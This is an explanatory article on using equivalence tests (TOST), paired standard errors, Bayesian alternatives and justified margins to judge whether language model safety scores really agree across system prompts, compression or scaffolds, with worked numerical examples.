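# Equivalence tests and specification curves in reporting language model evaluations

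## What does it mean to say that two safety scores agree?

Equivalence testing and specification curve analysis are statistical methods for supporting a claim that a change made little difference. People who test language models need such claims fairly often. When a developer gives a model new standing instructions, compresses it to run more cheaply, or wraps it in a scaffold (a program that splits up tasks, calls tools or passes answers between several model calls), they have to decide whether earlier safety results still hold. Equivalence testing comes from clinical trials, and specification curve analysis comes from the social sciences, where researchers developed it after many published findings had failed to replicate. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and used both methods to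 report the results.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the responses. In a safety benchmark, an item may be a request that a model should refuse, a harmless request that it should answer, or a question whose wording invites a biased or flattering reply. A person, a simple program or an LLM judge (a second language model that scores the first model's responses) marks each response as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of items with a safe response. A condition is one fixed way of running the model on the benchmark, such as with or without a given system prompt.

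Differences between scores are in percentage points (pp), so 90% and 88% differ by 2 pp. If the score is the percentage of safe responses, a drop from 90% to 88% is also a rise in unsafe responses from 10% to 12%, which is a fifth more. Whether a reader thinks the change is small may depend on which figure they see first.

### An example with 1,000 items

Take an invented case. One model answers the same 1,000 items under two conditions, A and B, with these results:

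| | Safe under B | Unsafe under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe under A** | 836 | 64 | 900 |
| **Unsafe under A** | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| **Total** | 892 | 108 | 1,000 |

The safety score falls from 90.0% to 89.2%, a net difference of -0.8 pp. But 6.4% of the items went from safe to unsafe and 5.6% went from unsafe to safe, so the two conditions disagree on 120 items, or 12%. This percentage is the discordance rate, which some papers call churn or the flip rate. It can't be calculated from the net difference alone, because most of the changes cancel out there.

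In real evaluations, two scores can agree in total even though the individual results behind them differ a good deal. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied compressed reward models, which are models that rate other models' responses. Compressing one small model made 60 of its 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better, so its accuracy moved by 0.03 percentage points although 4% of its decisions had changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models differed in which items they got right.

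*The Vulnerability Window* stresses that changed items do not necessarily mean damage. For safety, though, which items changed can matter a lot. If the 64 newly unsafe responses were all about weapons and the 56 newly safe ones were all about mild rudeness, the small net difference would not be reassuring. Singh advises reporting the discordance rate beside the net difference, which requires no further testing once the evaluator has the item-by-item results.

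### How much of the difference could be luck?

The -0.8 pp gap is uncertain mainly when the 1,000 items stand for something larger, such as all the requests of this kind that users might send. The evaluator already has every response to these exact items, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that the gap on a fixed set of items is a fixed quantity, which needs no hypothesis test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases the whole statistical treatment on the assumption that the items are a random draw from a very large, unseen population of possible items, and works out how far the score would move from one draw to the next. For most benchmarks this assumption is convenient but not literally true, since people wrote or picked the items by hand, and the results are less reliable the further the items are from a random draw.

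Results also vary by chance because the model may answer the same item differently on a second run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Part of the 12% discordance in the example would probably appear even if the evaluator ran condition A twice. Averaging several responses per item reduces prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise when comparing models item by item, but all the data came from tests of correctness, not safety.

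The standard error puts a number on this variation. It is, roughly, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one across repeated draws. To compute it, give each item a value of -1 if it went from safe to unsafe, +1 if it went from unsafe to safe, and 0 if it stayed the same. The average of these values is the net difference, -0.008. The average of their squares is the discordance rate, 0.12, because -1 and +1 both have a square of 1. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of items and taking the root gives the standard error:

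standard error = √( (discordance rate − difference²) / number of items )

= √( (0.12 − 0.008²) / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.011, or about 1.1 pp.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same variance for language models, and medical statisticians have long used it. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) includes a worked example that is useful for checking code. Among 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, only the patient with a fungal infection died in 20 pairs, and only the other patient died in 8. The difference is 0.2, the discordance rate is 28/60, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.084, which matches the reported value.

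In the language model example, the squared difference is tiny (0.000064), so the paired standard error depends almost entirely on the discordance rate. Two published totals don't include that rate, so they are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. Someone who has only 90.0% and 89.2% must treat the two runs as if they had used separate sets of items, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 pp instead of 1.1 pp. The overestimate can be much larger. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for scores near 50% and a discordance rate of 10%, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

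The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from -2.9 to +1.3 pp. If an evaluator repeatedly drew new items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret such figures, reports that many respondents overstate how certain they can be that the interval contains the true value.

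The p-value is a narrower measure. It is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 64 to 56 if the true difference were zero, so that each of the 120 changed items was a coin toss between getting worse and getting better. Here it is about 0.5 (0.47 with the usual approximation, 0.52 with an exact count). By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With that threshold, the test will still report a difference about one time in twenty when there is none, which is called a false positive.

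Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. It depends on the size of the difference, the discordance rate and the number of items. If condition B truly lowered safety by 2 pp, a 1,000-item test like this one would find a significant difference only about 45% of the time. The true difference would have to be about 3.1 pp for the test to have the customary 80% power. Similarly, in an example of Miller's, detecting a 3 pp difference with 80% power requires 969 items, and he therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

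A p-value of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the two conditions agree. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a statistically significant difference as one that matters. Gringras found a pooled difference of -0.8 pp for two of the three scaffolds, the same size as in the invented case, but it was statistically significant because the study used 60,112 scored responses. Neither p-value shows whether a difference of 0.8 pp matters.

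These figures also assume that the items are independent of each other. Benchmarks often break this assumption by including ten rewordings of one request, or several questions about one passage. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error of a single model's score up to three times larger on a reading test. The usual remedy is to treat each group as one unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

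### The doubt that a confidence interval leaves out

Now suppose that a colleague reads the 64 items that went from safe to unsafe. On 12 of them, the response under condition B broke off before it reached an answer, and the scoring program counted every unfinished response as unsafe. That rule is defensible, since a user who gets half a response hasn't received a safe one. But one could also defend leaving these items out, on the ground that a technical failure isn't evidence of how the model behaves. Without them there are 988 items, of which 52 got worse and 56 got better. The difference changes sign, to +0.4 pp with an interval from -1.7 to +2.5, even though the responses are the same as before.

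Another sample of items might have changed the difference between the scores, and so might another defensible analysis of the same responses. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling. Adding items will not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of analysis, and may make the disagreement between analyses look worse. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the first rule would give an interval from -1.5 to -0.1 pp, a statistically significant fall in safety, while the second would give one from about -0.3 to +1.1 pp, which would not be a significant change. Both intervals would be narrow, but the evaluator would still have to choose between the rules.

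This freedom is called researcher degrees of freedom, a term that *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) traces to a 2011 paper by Simmons and colleagues. It covers the many choices researchers make when they analyse data, such as which cases to exclude, how to treat missing values and which statistical model to fit. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) describe many of these choices as both arbitrary and defensible, and add that the people who make them usually have an interest in a publishable story. A developer who wants to find that a cheaper model is as safe as the old one also has an interest in the result.

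Even an honest analyst who runs only one test can get an invalid p-value if they choose the test after looking at the data, because different data would have led them to a different test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) makes this argument, which is usually called the garden of forking paths.

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, 2024) reports that when 164 research teams in finance tested the same hypotheses on the same data, the variation between their results was sizable, and the teams underestimated it. Carefully recording each team's analysis choices may not remove the problem. *ForkSCOPE* cites a similar study by Breznau and colleagues in which the choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variance in results.

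Evaluations of language models leave at least as much room for analysts' choices. Gringras lists 29 researcher degrees of freedom for a single study, and the choices he varies include how to handle responses that a program cannot parse, as in the example of the unfinished answers. Singh changed the rule by which a program picked the final answer out of a model's text on a mathematics benchmark, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% although the text was the same. That was one model on one task, and presumably an extreme case. Kotawala compares two models whose scores on a benchmark of 10,042 items differ by only 0.46 pp. One standard version of the paired test gives a p-value of 0.049 and another gives 0.054, so whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level depends on which version the analyst uses.

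Large samples can also mislead in real data. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined the usual error estimates for scores from an LLM judge. These estimates ignore how much the scores would change with another judge model or different wording of the judge's instructions. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a figure that depended partly on the choice of judge.

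An equivalence test, usually two one-sided tests (TOST), addresses the first doubt by checking whether the difference, allowing for sampling error, lies within a margin the evaluator declared in advance. A specification curve addresses the second by showing the estimates from all the defensible analyses side by side.

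## How does an equivalence test differ from an ordinary significance test?

In an ordinary significance test, the analyst assumes that two conditions have the same true score and checks whether the data would be surprising if so. In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes instead that the true scores differ by at least some margin, and makes the same check. Showing that two conditions agree therefore requires evidence against a difference that large, and failing to find a difference is not enough.

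An ordinary significance test on a small sample will rarely detect a difference. Suppose an evaluator uses only 40 items, and under condition B five responses change from safe to unsafe while none changes the other way. The safety score has fallen by 12.5 pp. But if the condition had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way one time in 16. The p-value is therefore 0.06, and the fall is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With only five changed items, no result could be significant. If "not significant" meant "the same", a developer could pass almost any model by testing it on few enough items.

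Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered it a far greater problem than the reverse mistake of treating every significant difference as important. Alderson (2004) reused their title for an editorial in the same journal, the BMJ, warning that studies without a significant result may simply have been too small to exclude important differences. A letter by Altman and Bland (2004), *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, gives an example. Investigators in one trial had concluded that removing the adenoids is not effective against further ear infections, but their 95% confidence interval was compatible with an absolute risk reduction of 18%, so the trial had neither shown nor excluded a benefit of that size.

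Psychologists have made the same mistake. By August 2016, *Social Psychological and Personality Science* had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect". Lakens (2017) checked them by hand for *Equivalence Tests* and found that almost all of them had concluded there was no effect because a result was non-significant.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model is equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, but without a margin, readers can't tell how large a loss the developer believes the data rule out.

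### From generic drugs to psychology

According to a textbook chapter by Lakens, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Hodges and Lehmann were the first to discuss the problem, in 1954. They suggested testing whether two averages differ by more than the smallest difference of practical interest. The methods in use today come mostly from drug development. To sell a generic drug, a company has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original does, which is called bioequivalence. The incentive is large because developing a generic typically costs 1% or less of what developing a new drug costs (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997, *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*).

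For some time, analysts of these trials used a two-step rule called the power approach. They first ran an ordinary significance test. If the result was not significant, and they estimated that the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin, they declared the two drugs equivalent. The power requirement stopped very small studies from passing.

Under the power approach, drugs can fail to qualify as equivalent because the study is precise. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, gives an example with a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. The drugs are judged equivalent if the standard error is 6. If it is 2, the same difference becomes statistically significant and the drugs fail, although the estimate is much more reliable and still well inside the margin.

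The same thing would happen in the invented evaluation with a fall in safety of 0.8 pp and a discordance rate of 12%, if the evaluator had declared a margin of 2 pp in either direction. With 4,000 items, the fall is not significant (p = 0.14) and the power to detect a 2 pp difference is about 95%, so an evaluator using the power approach would call the two conditions equivalent. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the fall is significant (p = 0.02) and the evaluator would have to withdraw the claim.

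Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, also calculated how often the power approach would wrongly declare two drugs equivalent. The rate could be as high as 9.6% in a study with 40 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data there is for estimating the noise), and this maximum approaches 20% as studies get larger. Many users believed the rate was 5%, because they ran the significance test at that level. In very precise studies the rate drops almost to zero, but the chance of correctly declaring two slightly different drugs equivalent drops too.

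Schuirmann recommended TOST instead, and showed that it leads to the same conclusions as a confidence interval method that Westlake had proposed. By the time Brown and colleagues wrote, regulators in the United States and the European Community recommended TOST as the standard test.

Methodologists tried several times to bring equivalence tests into psychology, but the tests only became popular there during the replication crisis. Researchers who repeated a famous experiment and found no significant effect wanted to say more than that. Lakens thought earlier attempts had failed partly because no convenient software existed, so he published a spreadsheet and a software package with his 2017 paper. In 2018, Lakens, Scheel and Isager published a tutorial, *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, with detailed examples of how to run and report the tests. Enough psychologists have since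 used the method that *Tipping the analytical scales* (Marshall, Occhipinti and Loxton, 2023) could review how they apply it.

### How the two tests work

Call the observed difference d, the margin m and the standard error SE. TOST has two null hypotheses, which are the claims that the evaluator tries to reject:

- Lower test: the true difference is -m or lower. In the example, condition B is less safe by 2 pp or more.
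- Upper test: the true difference is +m or higher. Condition B is safer by 2 pp or more.

If the data reject both claims, the only possibility left is that the true difference lies between -m and +m. The test statistics are

z(lower) = (d + m) / SE

z(upper) = (m − d) / SE.

Each of the two test statistics is the distance from the observed difference to one edge of the margin, in standard errors. An ordinary test uses d / SE, the distance to zero. To conclude equivalence at the usual 5% level, both statistics must be at least 1.645, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Schuirmann's version uses Student's t distribution, which gives a somewhat larger threshold in small samples. With a thousand items, the two thresholds are practically the same.

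For the 1,000-item evaluation, d is -0.8 pp and the standard error is 1.095 pp. This gives

z(lower) = (-0.8 + 2) / 1.095 = 1.10, with a p-value of 0.14

z(upper) = (2 + 0.8) / 1.095 = 2.56, with a p-value of 0.005.

The data are good evidence against condition B being safer by at least 2 pp, but only weak evidence against it being less safe by at least 2 pp. Equivalence requires ruling out both, so the p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values, 0.14. Researchers often report only the larger one, because if it is below 0.05, the smaller one is too.

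An evaluator can get the same verdict from a confidence interval without calculating any p-values. The lower test is significant when (d + m) / SE is at least 1.645. Multiplying by SE and moving the terms around turns this into

d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m.

The lower test is significant when d − 1.645 × SE, the bottom end of the 90% confidence interval, is no lower than −m. The upper test is significant when d + 1.645 × SE, the top end of that interval, is no higher than +m. Both tests are significant exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. SAS, a statistical software company, states this rule in the documentation of its equivalence test, and its program displays the 90% interval next to the usual 95% one.

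The 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, which matches the 5% level of each of the two tests, so using it doesn't relax the standard, as people sometimes suspect. Using the 95% interval would mean running each test at the 2.5% level, which can matter in practice. For one comparison of two compressed models, Singh reports a difference of -0.58 pp with a 95% interval from -2.24 to +1.34 pp. This interval extends past a margin of 2 pp, but the narrower 90% interval might not, so Singh gives no verdict on equivalence.

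TOST uses two tests at 5% but needs no correction for multiple testing, because the evaluator declares equivalence only if both are significant. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Researchers who would be satisfied with a significant result from either test should use a stricter threshold, since two independent tests will produce at least one false positive almost 10% of the time. In TOST, suppose the true difference is exactly -2 pp, so the conditions are not equivalent. The evaluator can mistakenly declare them equivalent only if the lower test is significant, which happens 5% of the time. Requiring the upper test to be significant too can only make the mistake less frequent. If the true difference is -3 pp, the mistake happens well under 1% of the time with 1,000 items.

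Someone who makes several equivalence claims still needs a correction to limit the chance that any of them is false. With five claims, for example, they could run each one-sided test at 1%. The matching interval is then the 98% interval, because its coverage is 100% minus twice the level of each test.

### The four possible verdicts

The ordinary test and the equivalence test can each be significant or not, so there are four combinations. The table shows the same fall of 0.8 pp at three sample sizes, and a larger, hypothetical fall with 1,000 items, where 72 got worse and 48 got better. The discordance rate is 12% and the margin is 2 pp throughout.

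| Items | Difference | 90% interval | p-value, ordinary test | p-value, TOST | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | -0.8 pp | -2.6 to +1.0 | 0.47 | 0.14 | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | -0.8 pp | -1.7 to +0.1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | Equivalent, not significantly different |
| 10,000 | -0.8 pp | -1.4 to -0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | Significantly different and equivalent |
| 1,000 | -2.4 pp | -4.2 to -0.6 | 0.03 | 0.64 | Significantly different, not equivalent |

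With 1,000 items and a fall of 0.8 pp, the evaluator can't conclude that condition B changed the safety score, but also can't rule out a fall of 2 pp or more. An ordinary test would have given "no significant difference" at both 1,000 and 4,000 items. The equivalence test shows that 4,000 items were enough to rule out a fall that large and 1,000 were not.

A result can be both significantly different and equivalent because the two tests compare the difference with different values. With 10,000 items, the evaluator can reject both a difference of zero and a difference of 2 pp or more. Condition B is probably a little less safe, but by an amount the evaluator declared negligible before seeing the results. This outcome should be fairly common in large evaluations, since two different prompts or programs will rarely have exactly the same effect on a model.

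A result that is significantly different and not equivalent doesn't show that the difference is larger than the margin. In the last row of the table, the interval runs from -4.2 to -0.6 pp, so the true fall could be 1 pp. An observed fall of 1.5 pp on 10,000 items would get the same verdict, because the 90% interval would reach just past the margin, to -2.1 pp. To show that safety fell by more than 2 pp, the whole interval would have to lie below -2 pp. Lakens's chapter calls this a minimum effect test.

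As the sample grows, the verdicts don't always follow the order of the table's first three rows. In an example from the same chapter, two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, with a margin of 0.5 points, and the result is inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the groups are both significantly different (p = 0.003) and equivalent (p = 0.048). With 100 in each group, they would have been significantly different but not equivalent. Because 0.32 is closer to the edge of the margin than to zero, it takes less data to reject zero than to reject the edge. In the language model example, -0.8 pp is closer to zero than to -2 pp, so equivalence comes first.

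Lakens describes a published case in which two groups were statistically equivalent and not significantly different. An earlier experiment had found that people who saw organic food made harsher moral judgements. In a replication, the average judgement on a 7-point scale was 5.25 for the 95 people in the control group and 5.22 for the 89 people who had seen organic food. The replicators used a margin of 0.384 points, based on the effect size the original study could have detected. The two one-sided tests rejected an effect of 0.384 points or more in either direction, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004.

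They don't show that organic food has no effect, and Lakens's chapter advises against writing "no effect" after an equivalence test, or even calling two groups' results "similar" or "comparable". A report should name the margin wherever it states the conclusion. For the evaluation with 4,000 items, one could write, "We reject a difference of 2 pp or more in either direction, with each one-sided test at the 5% level." A true fall of 1.5 pp, or 15 more unsafe responses per thousand requests, is still possible.

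Statistical tests also cannot fix a badly run experiment, which often makes differences harder to find and so can make two conditions look equivalent. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) added a control to address this. They asked professional translators to rate Korean translations of English documents. Some came from a single system, while others mixed passages from several systems and so were inconsistent. The average ratings were 86.11 and 86.93 on a 100-point scale, and TOST showed them to be equivalent within a preset margin of 3 points.

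When other raters saw two versions side by side and had to choose the one that read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent version in 87.3% of trials. People could therefore perceive the inconsistency, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from the ratings, which didn't detect it, that mixing the passages did no noticeable harm.

A safety evaluation could go wrong in the same way. If an LLM judge marks nearly every response as safe, almost any two conditions will come out equivalent. Evaluators could use a similar control by including a condition they already know is less safe and checking that it scores lower.

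### What Bayesian methods would say about the same numbers

TOST limits how often an evaluator will wrongly declare equivalence in the long run. It doesn't give the probability that the two conditions are equivalent. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which describes uncertainty about the true difference with a probability distribution. The evaluator chooses a prior distribution, which represents what they believed before the test, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution.

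Suppose an analyst's prior for the true difference is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 pp. The analyst then thinks there is about a 68% chance that the true difference is within 5 pp of zero, and only a 31% chance that it is within the 2 pp margin. If the observed fall is 0.8 pp, the probability that the true difference is within the margin rises to 87% after 1,000 items, 98.7% after 4,000 and 99.98% after 10,000.

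Bayesians call the range inside the margin a region of practical equivalence, or ROPE. In Kruschke's procedure, the analyst takes the interval that contains the most probable values, often 95% of the posterior distribution, and declares equivalence if the whole interval lies inside the ROPE. This is close to TOST, and Lakens notes that the two methods would give identical results with a completely flat prior and intervals of the same width. With a flat prior in the 1,000-item example, the probability that condition B is less safe by 2 pp or more would be 0.14, equal to the p-value of the lower test, although the two mean different things.

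Unlike TOST, the Bayesian method can use good prior information, such as results from earlier versions of the same model. But the evaluator has to choose the width of the interval without an error rate to determine it. The chapter quotes McElreath, who recommends intervals of 67%, 89% and 97% because they are prime numbers and so easy to remember. An evaluator who uses an informative prior has to run simulations to find out how often the procedure would pass an unsafe condition.

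The Bayes factor is a different Bayesian tool. It compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Here one hypothesis is that the true difference is exactly zero, and the other is that it comes from the prior distribution. If s is the standard deviation of the prior, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is

√(1 + s²/SE²) × exp( −(d²/2) × (1/SE² − 1/(SE² + s²)) ).

For the running example, with s = 5 pp, the results are:

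| Items | p-value, TOST | Probability of lying inside the margin | Bayes factor for exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 87% | 3.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.014 | 98.7% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 99.98% | 1.0 |

The evidence for equivalence gets stronger from row to row, while the evidence that the difference is exactly zero disappears. With 1,000 items, the data are 3.6 times as likely under no difference as under the alternative, because the alternative puts much of its prior probability on differences of 5 or 10 pp, which the data make very implausible. With 10,000 items, the observed fall is 2.3 standard errors from zero, but the alternative's wide prior roughly offsets this evidence, so the data favor neither hypothesis by much. With 50,000 items and the same proportions, the Bayes factor would be about 19,000 to 1 against a difference of exactly zero, even though the conditions would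 still be equivalent within 2 pp.

A Bayes factor that tests whether an effect is exactly zero isn't a substitute for an equivalence test. It might suit someone who wants to know whether a supposedly harmless software change affects the model's answers at all. But an evaluator deciding whether a new system prompt lowers safety by enough to matter already expects some effect and needs to know how large it is.

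The Bayes factor also depends heavily on the prior. With 1,000 items, it is 14 if the prior has a standard deviation of 20 pp and only 1.2 if the standard deviation is 1 pp. Widening the prior lowers the probability of lying inside the margin only from 87% to 86%. The narrow prior raises it to 99%, but that prior put 95% of its probability inside the margin before the test. An analyst who reports either number should show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

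Lakens thinks the Bayesian and frequentist methods address complementary questions, and suggests reporting them together. In *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues present both as ways to avoid treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. For a pass-or-fail decision about safety, TOST seems the better default, because two evaluators with the same data and margin will reach the same verdict without having to agree on a prior.

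### Is TOST too strict?

The main technical objection to TOST is that it is conservative in imprecise studies, meaning that it declares equivalence less often than a 5% error rate would allow. In the example with 1,000 items, if the true difference were -2 pp, the evaluator would wrongly declare equivalence only 2.8% of the time. If the true difference were zero, they would correctly declare equivalence only 14% of the time. With 800 items and the same discordance rate, they could never declare equivalence, because the 90% interval would extend past the margin on both sides even if the observed difference were zero.

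Brown and colleagues show that TOST is biased, in the technical sense that two truly equivalent drugs can have less than a 5% chance of passing. That chance falls towards zero as the noise increases. They also construct a test that keeps the error rate at 5% and is always at least as likely as TOST to pass equivalent drugs. When the standard error is 0.55 times the margin and the true difference is zero, the new test is almost twice as likely as TOST to pass them.

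Hauck and Anderson proposed a more powerful test before Schuirmann's paper appeared. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests, whereas TOST uses the larger of the two. Schuirmann objected that if these p-values were 0.44 and 0.40, there would be practically no evidence against a large difference in either direction, yet Hauck and Anderson's p-value would be 0.04, and the analyst would declare the drugs equivalent. The same problem can arise in a small safety evaluation. If three of 50 items got worse and three got better, the 90% interval would run from about -8 to +8 pp, but because the observed difference is zero, the two one-sided p-values would be equal and Hauck and Anderson's p-value would be zero.

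Schuirmann replied that some studies are inadequate and should have no chance of establishing equivalence. He conceded that Hauck and Anderson's test had real advantages at moderately low precision, and thought a compromise might be best. Brown and colleagues were not convinced that a good test must always fail very noisy studies. They looked for a fundamental argument for this and didn't find one, but they offered a version of their test that does fail such studies, for readers who prefer it.

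For safety evaluations, Schuirmann's position seems more sensible. If very noisy data can establish equivalence, a developer has less reason to collect good data, and people who rely on the result can't easily tell that it came from a poor test. TOST also loses little power compared with the alternatives when the evaluation is large enough. Brown and colleagues found that the gain from their better tests was negligible when the standard error was less than 0.4 times the margin, which they say is common in well-designed studies. Lakens likewise thinks the small gain in power doesn't justify the added complexity.

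The better test helps most when the standard error is around 0.55 times the margin, as it is in the 1,000-item evaluation. When two conditions have no true difference, it would raise the chance of finding them equivalent from 14% to about 25%, so the evaluator would still usually fail to show equivalence. With 4,000 items, the standard error is 0.27 times the margin and the two tests perform almost identically.

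## How large a difference may still count as equivalent?

The result of an equivalence test depends as much on the margin as on the data. In the evaluation with 1,000 items, the safety score fell by 0.8 pp, with a 90% interval from -2.6 to +1.0 pp. The two conditions fail the test with a margin of 2 pp and pass with a margin of 3 pp. With a margin of 5 pp, even the statistically significant fall of 2.4 pp would count as equivalent. With a margin of 25 pp, an evaluator could declare equivalence after testing 40 items, of which five got worse and none got better.

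The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter to the people who rely on the result. Lakens calls this the smallest effect size of interest. Smaller differences may well be real, but nobody would act differently because of them.

An equivalence margin has to suit the metric's scale, and the translation study by Kim and colleagues appears to contain a slip on this point. Besides human ratings, they tested 14 automatic metrics, with a margin of 3 points for metrics that run from 0 to 100, 0.5 for a 25-point scale and 0.05 for scales from 0 to 1. But their results list a margin of 3 for three document-level metrics that seem to use the shorter scales. One of these seems to run from 0 to 1, where no two averages can differ by 3, so every comparison would pass. That metric would have passed at 0.05 too, but the other two, which seem to use the 25-point scale, would have failed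 at 0.5 because their 90% intervals extend to about -1.3.

### Where a margin can come from

The most direct way to justify a margin is to work backwards from a decision. Suppose that each week a company receives 100,000 requests like those in the benchmark, and its staff can handle at most 500 additional unsafe responses. The margin is 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5 percentage points. A reader who disagrees with the margin can say which of the two numbers they would change.

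An evaluator can also base the margin on measurement noise, treating a 1 pp difference between conditions as negligible if two runs of the same condition typically differ by that much. But a difference can be hard to measure and still do harm. A margin based on noise also gives developers the wrong incentive, since an erratic LLM judge would give them a wider margin. Schuirmann's complaint about tests that reward imprecise studies applies here too.

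A third option is to set the margin at a fraction of an effect that people already agree is important. If removing a model's safety instructions lowers the score by 20 pp, an evaluator might call a tenth of that negligible and set the margin at 2 pp. This method is weak because the evaluator chooses the comparison, and almost any margin looks small beside a drastic enough change.

### The same margin at different baselines

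A fall of 2 pp in a safety score doubles the number of unsafe responses if the score starts at 98%, but raises it by only a fifteenth if the score starts at 70%. The table shows the effect of this fall from four starting scores. The last column gives the fall that would raise the number of unsafe responses by a fifth.

| Safety score before | After a 2 pp fall | Unsafe responses per 1,000 | Change in unsafe responses | Size of the fall in standard deviations | Fall that adds a fifth |
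|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 5 → 25 | five times as many | 0.28 | 0.1 pp |
| 98% | 96% | 20 → 40 | twice as many | 0.14 | 0.4 pp |
| 90% | 88% | 100 → 120 | a fifth more | 0.07 | 2 pp |
| 70% | 68% | 300 → 320 | a fifteenth more | 0.04 | 6 pp |

A margin in percentage points makes good sense if each unsafe response does about the same harm, because a 2 pp rise means 2,000 more of them per 100,000 requests whatever the starting point. The argument for a ratio margin is that the starting point often reflects how serious the failures are. A developer who has brought unsafe responses down to 2% has probably done so because users or regulators wouldn't accept 4%. But a ratio margin also lets a model that already fails often get much worse. A safety score of 70%, for example, could fall by almost 6 pp. At very high scores, the allowed fall is so small that few evaluations could confirm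 that a model stayed within it.

The standard deviation is the least suitable unit for a safety score. When each item is either safe or unsafe, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the safety score, so it depends only on the baseline and doesn't measure harm. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. At a safety score of 90%, that is 6 percentage points, and a drop of that size would raise unsafe responses from 10% to 16%. Standard deviations make more sense for ratings whose points have no fixed meaning, such as a judge's score for the quality of an essay.

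The margin of ±2 percentage points that Gringras used in the scaffold study is fairly strict for a benchmark on which models score 70% and lax for one on which they score 98%. An evaluator who uses several benchmarks can avoid this inconsistency by declaring a separate margin for each.

### Rare and severe failures

Some failures are so serious that even a small number matters. Suppose that 0 of 1,000 responses under condition A and 10 of 1,000 under condition B contain working instructions for a weapon, and nothing else changes. The safety score falls by 1 pp. Because only 1% of the items changed, the standard error is 0.3 pp, and the 90% interval runs from about -1.5 to -0.5 pp. The conditions therefore count as equivalent within ±2 pp, even though severe failures have risen from zero to 1% and the exact p-value for the change is 0.002. In a service with a million such requests a day, a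 1% rate would produce 10,000 responses with working instructions.

A separate count of severe failures, with its own much smaller limit, would catch this. But a count of zero doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 items can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. With 40 items and no failures, the limit is 7.5%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 items without a failure.

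If no item changes between two conditions, the difference and the discordance rate are both zero, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The conditions would then count as equivalent within any margin, even after only 20 items. But by the rule of three, up to 15% of items in the wider population could still change. With 1,000 unchanged items, the discordance rate is probably below 0.3%, and the difference between the scores can't exceed that rate.

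### When only a fall in safety matters

Suppose a new system prompt worsens a model's results on 45 of 1,000 items and improves them on 75. The safety score rises by 3 pp, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 4.8 pp. TOST with a margin of 2 pp doesn't show equivalence, because the new prompt may be more than 2 pp safer, but that is no reason for a developer to reject the prompt.

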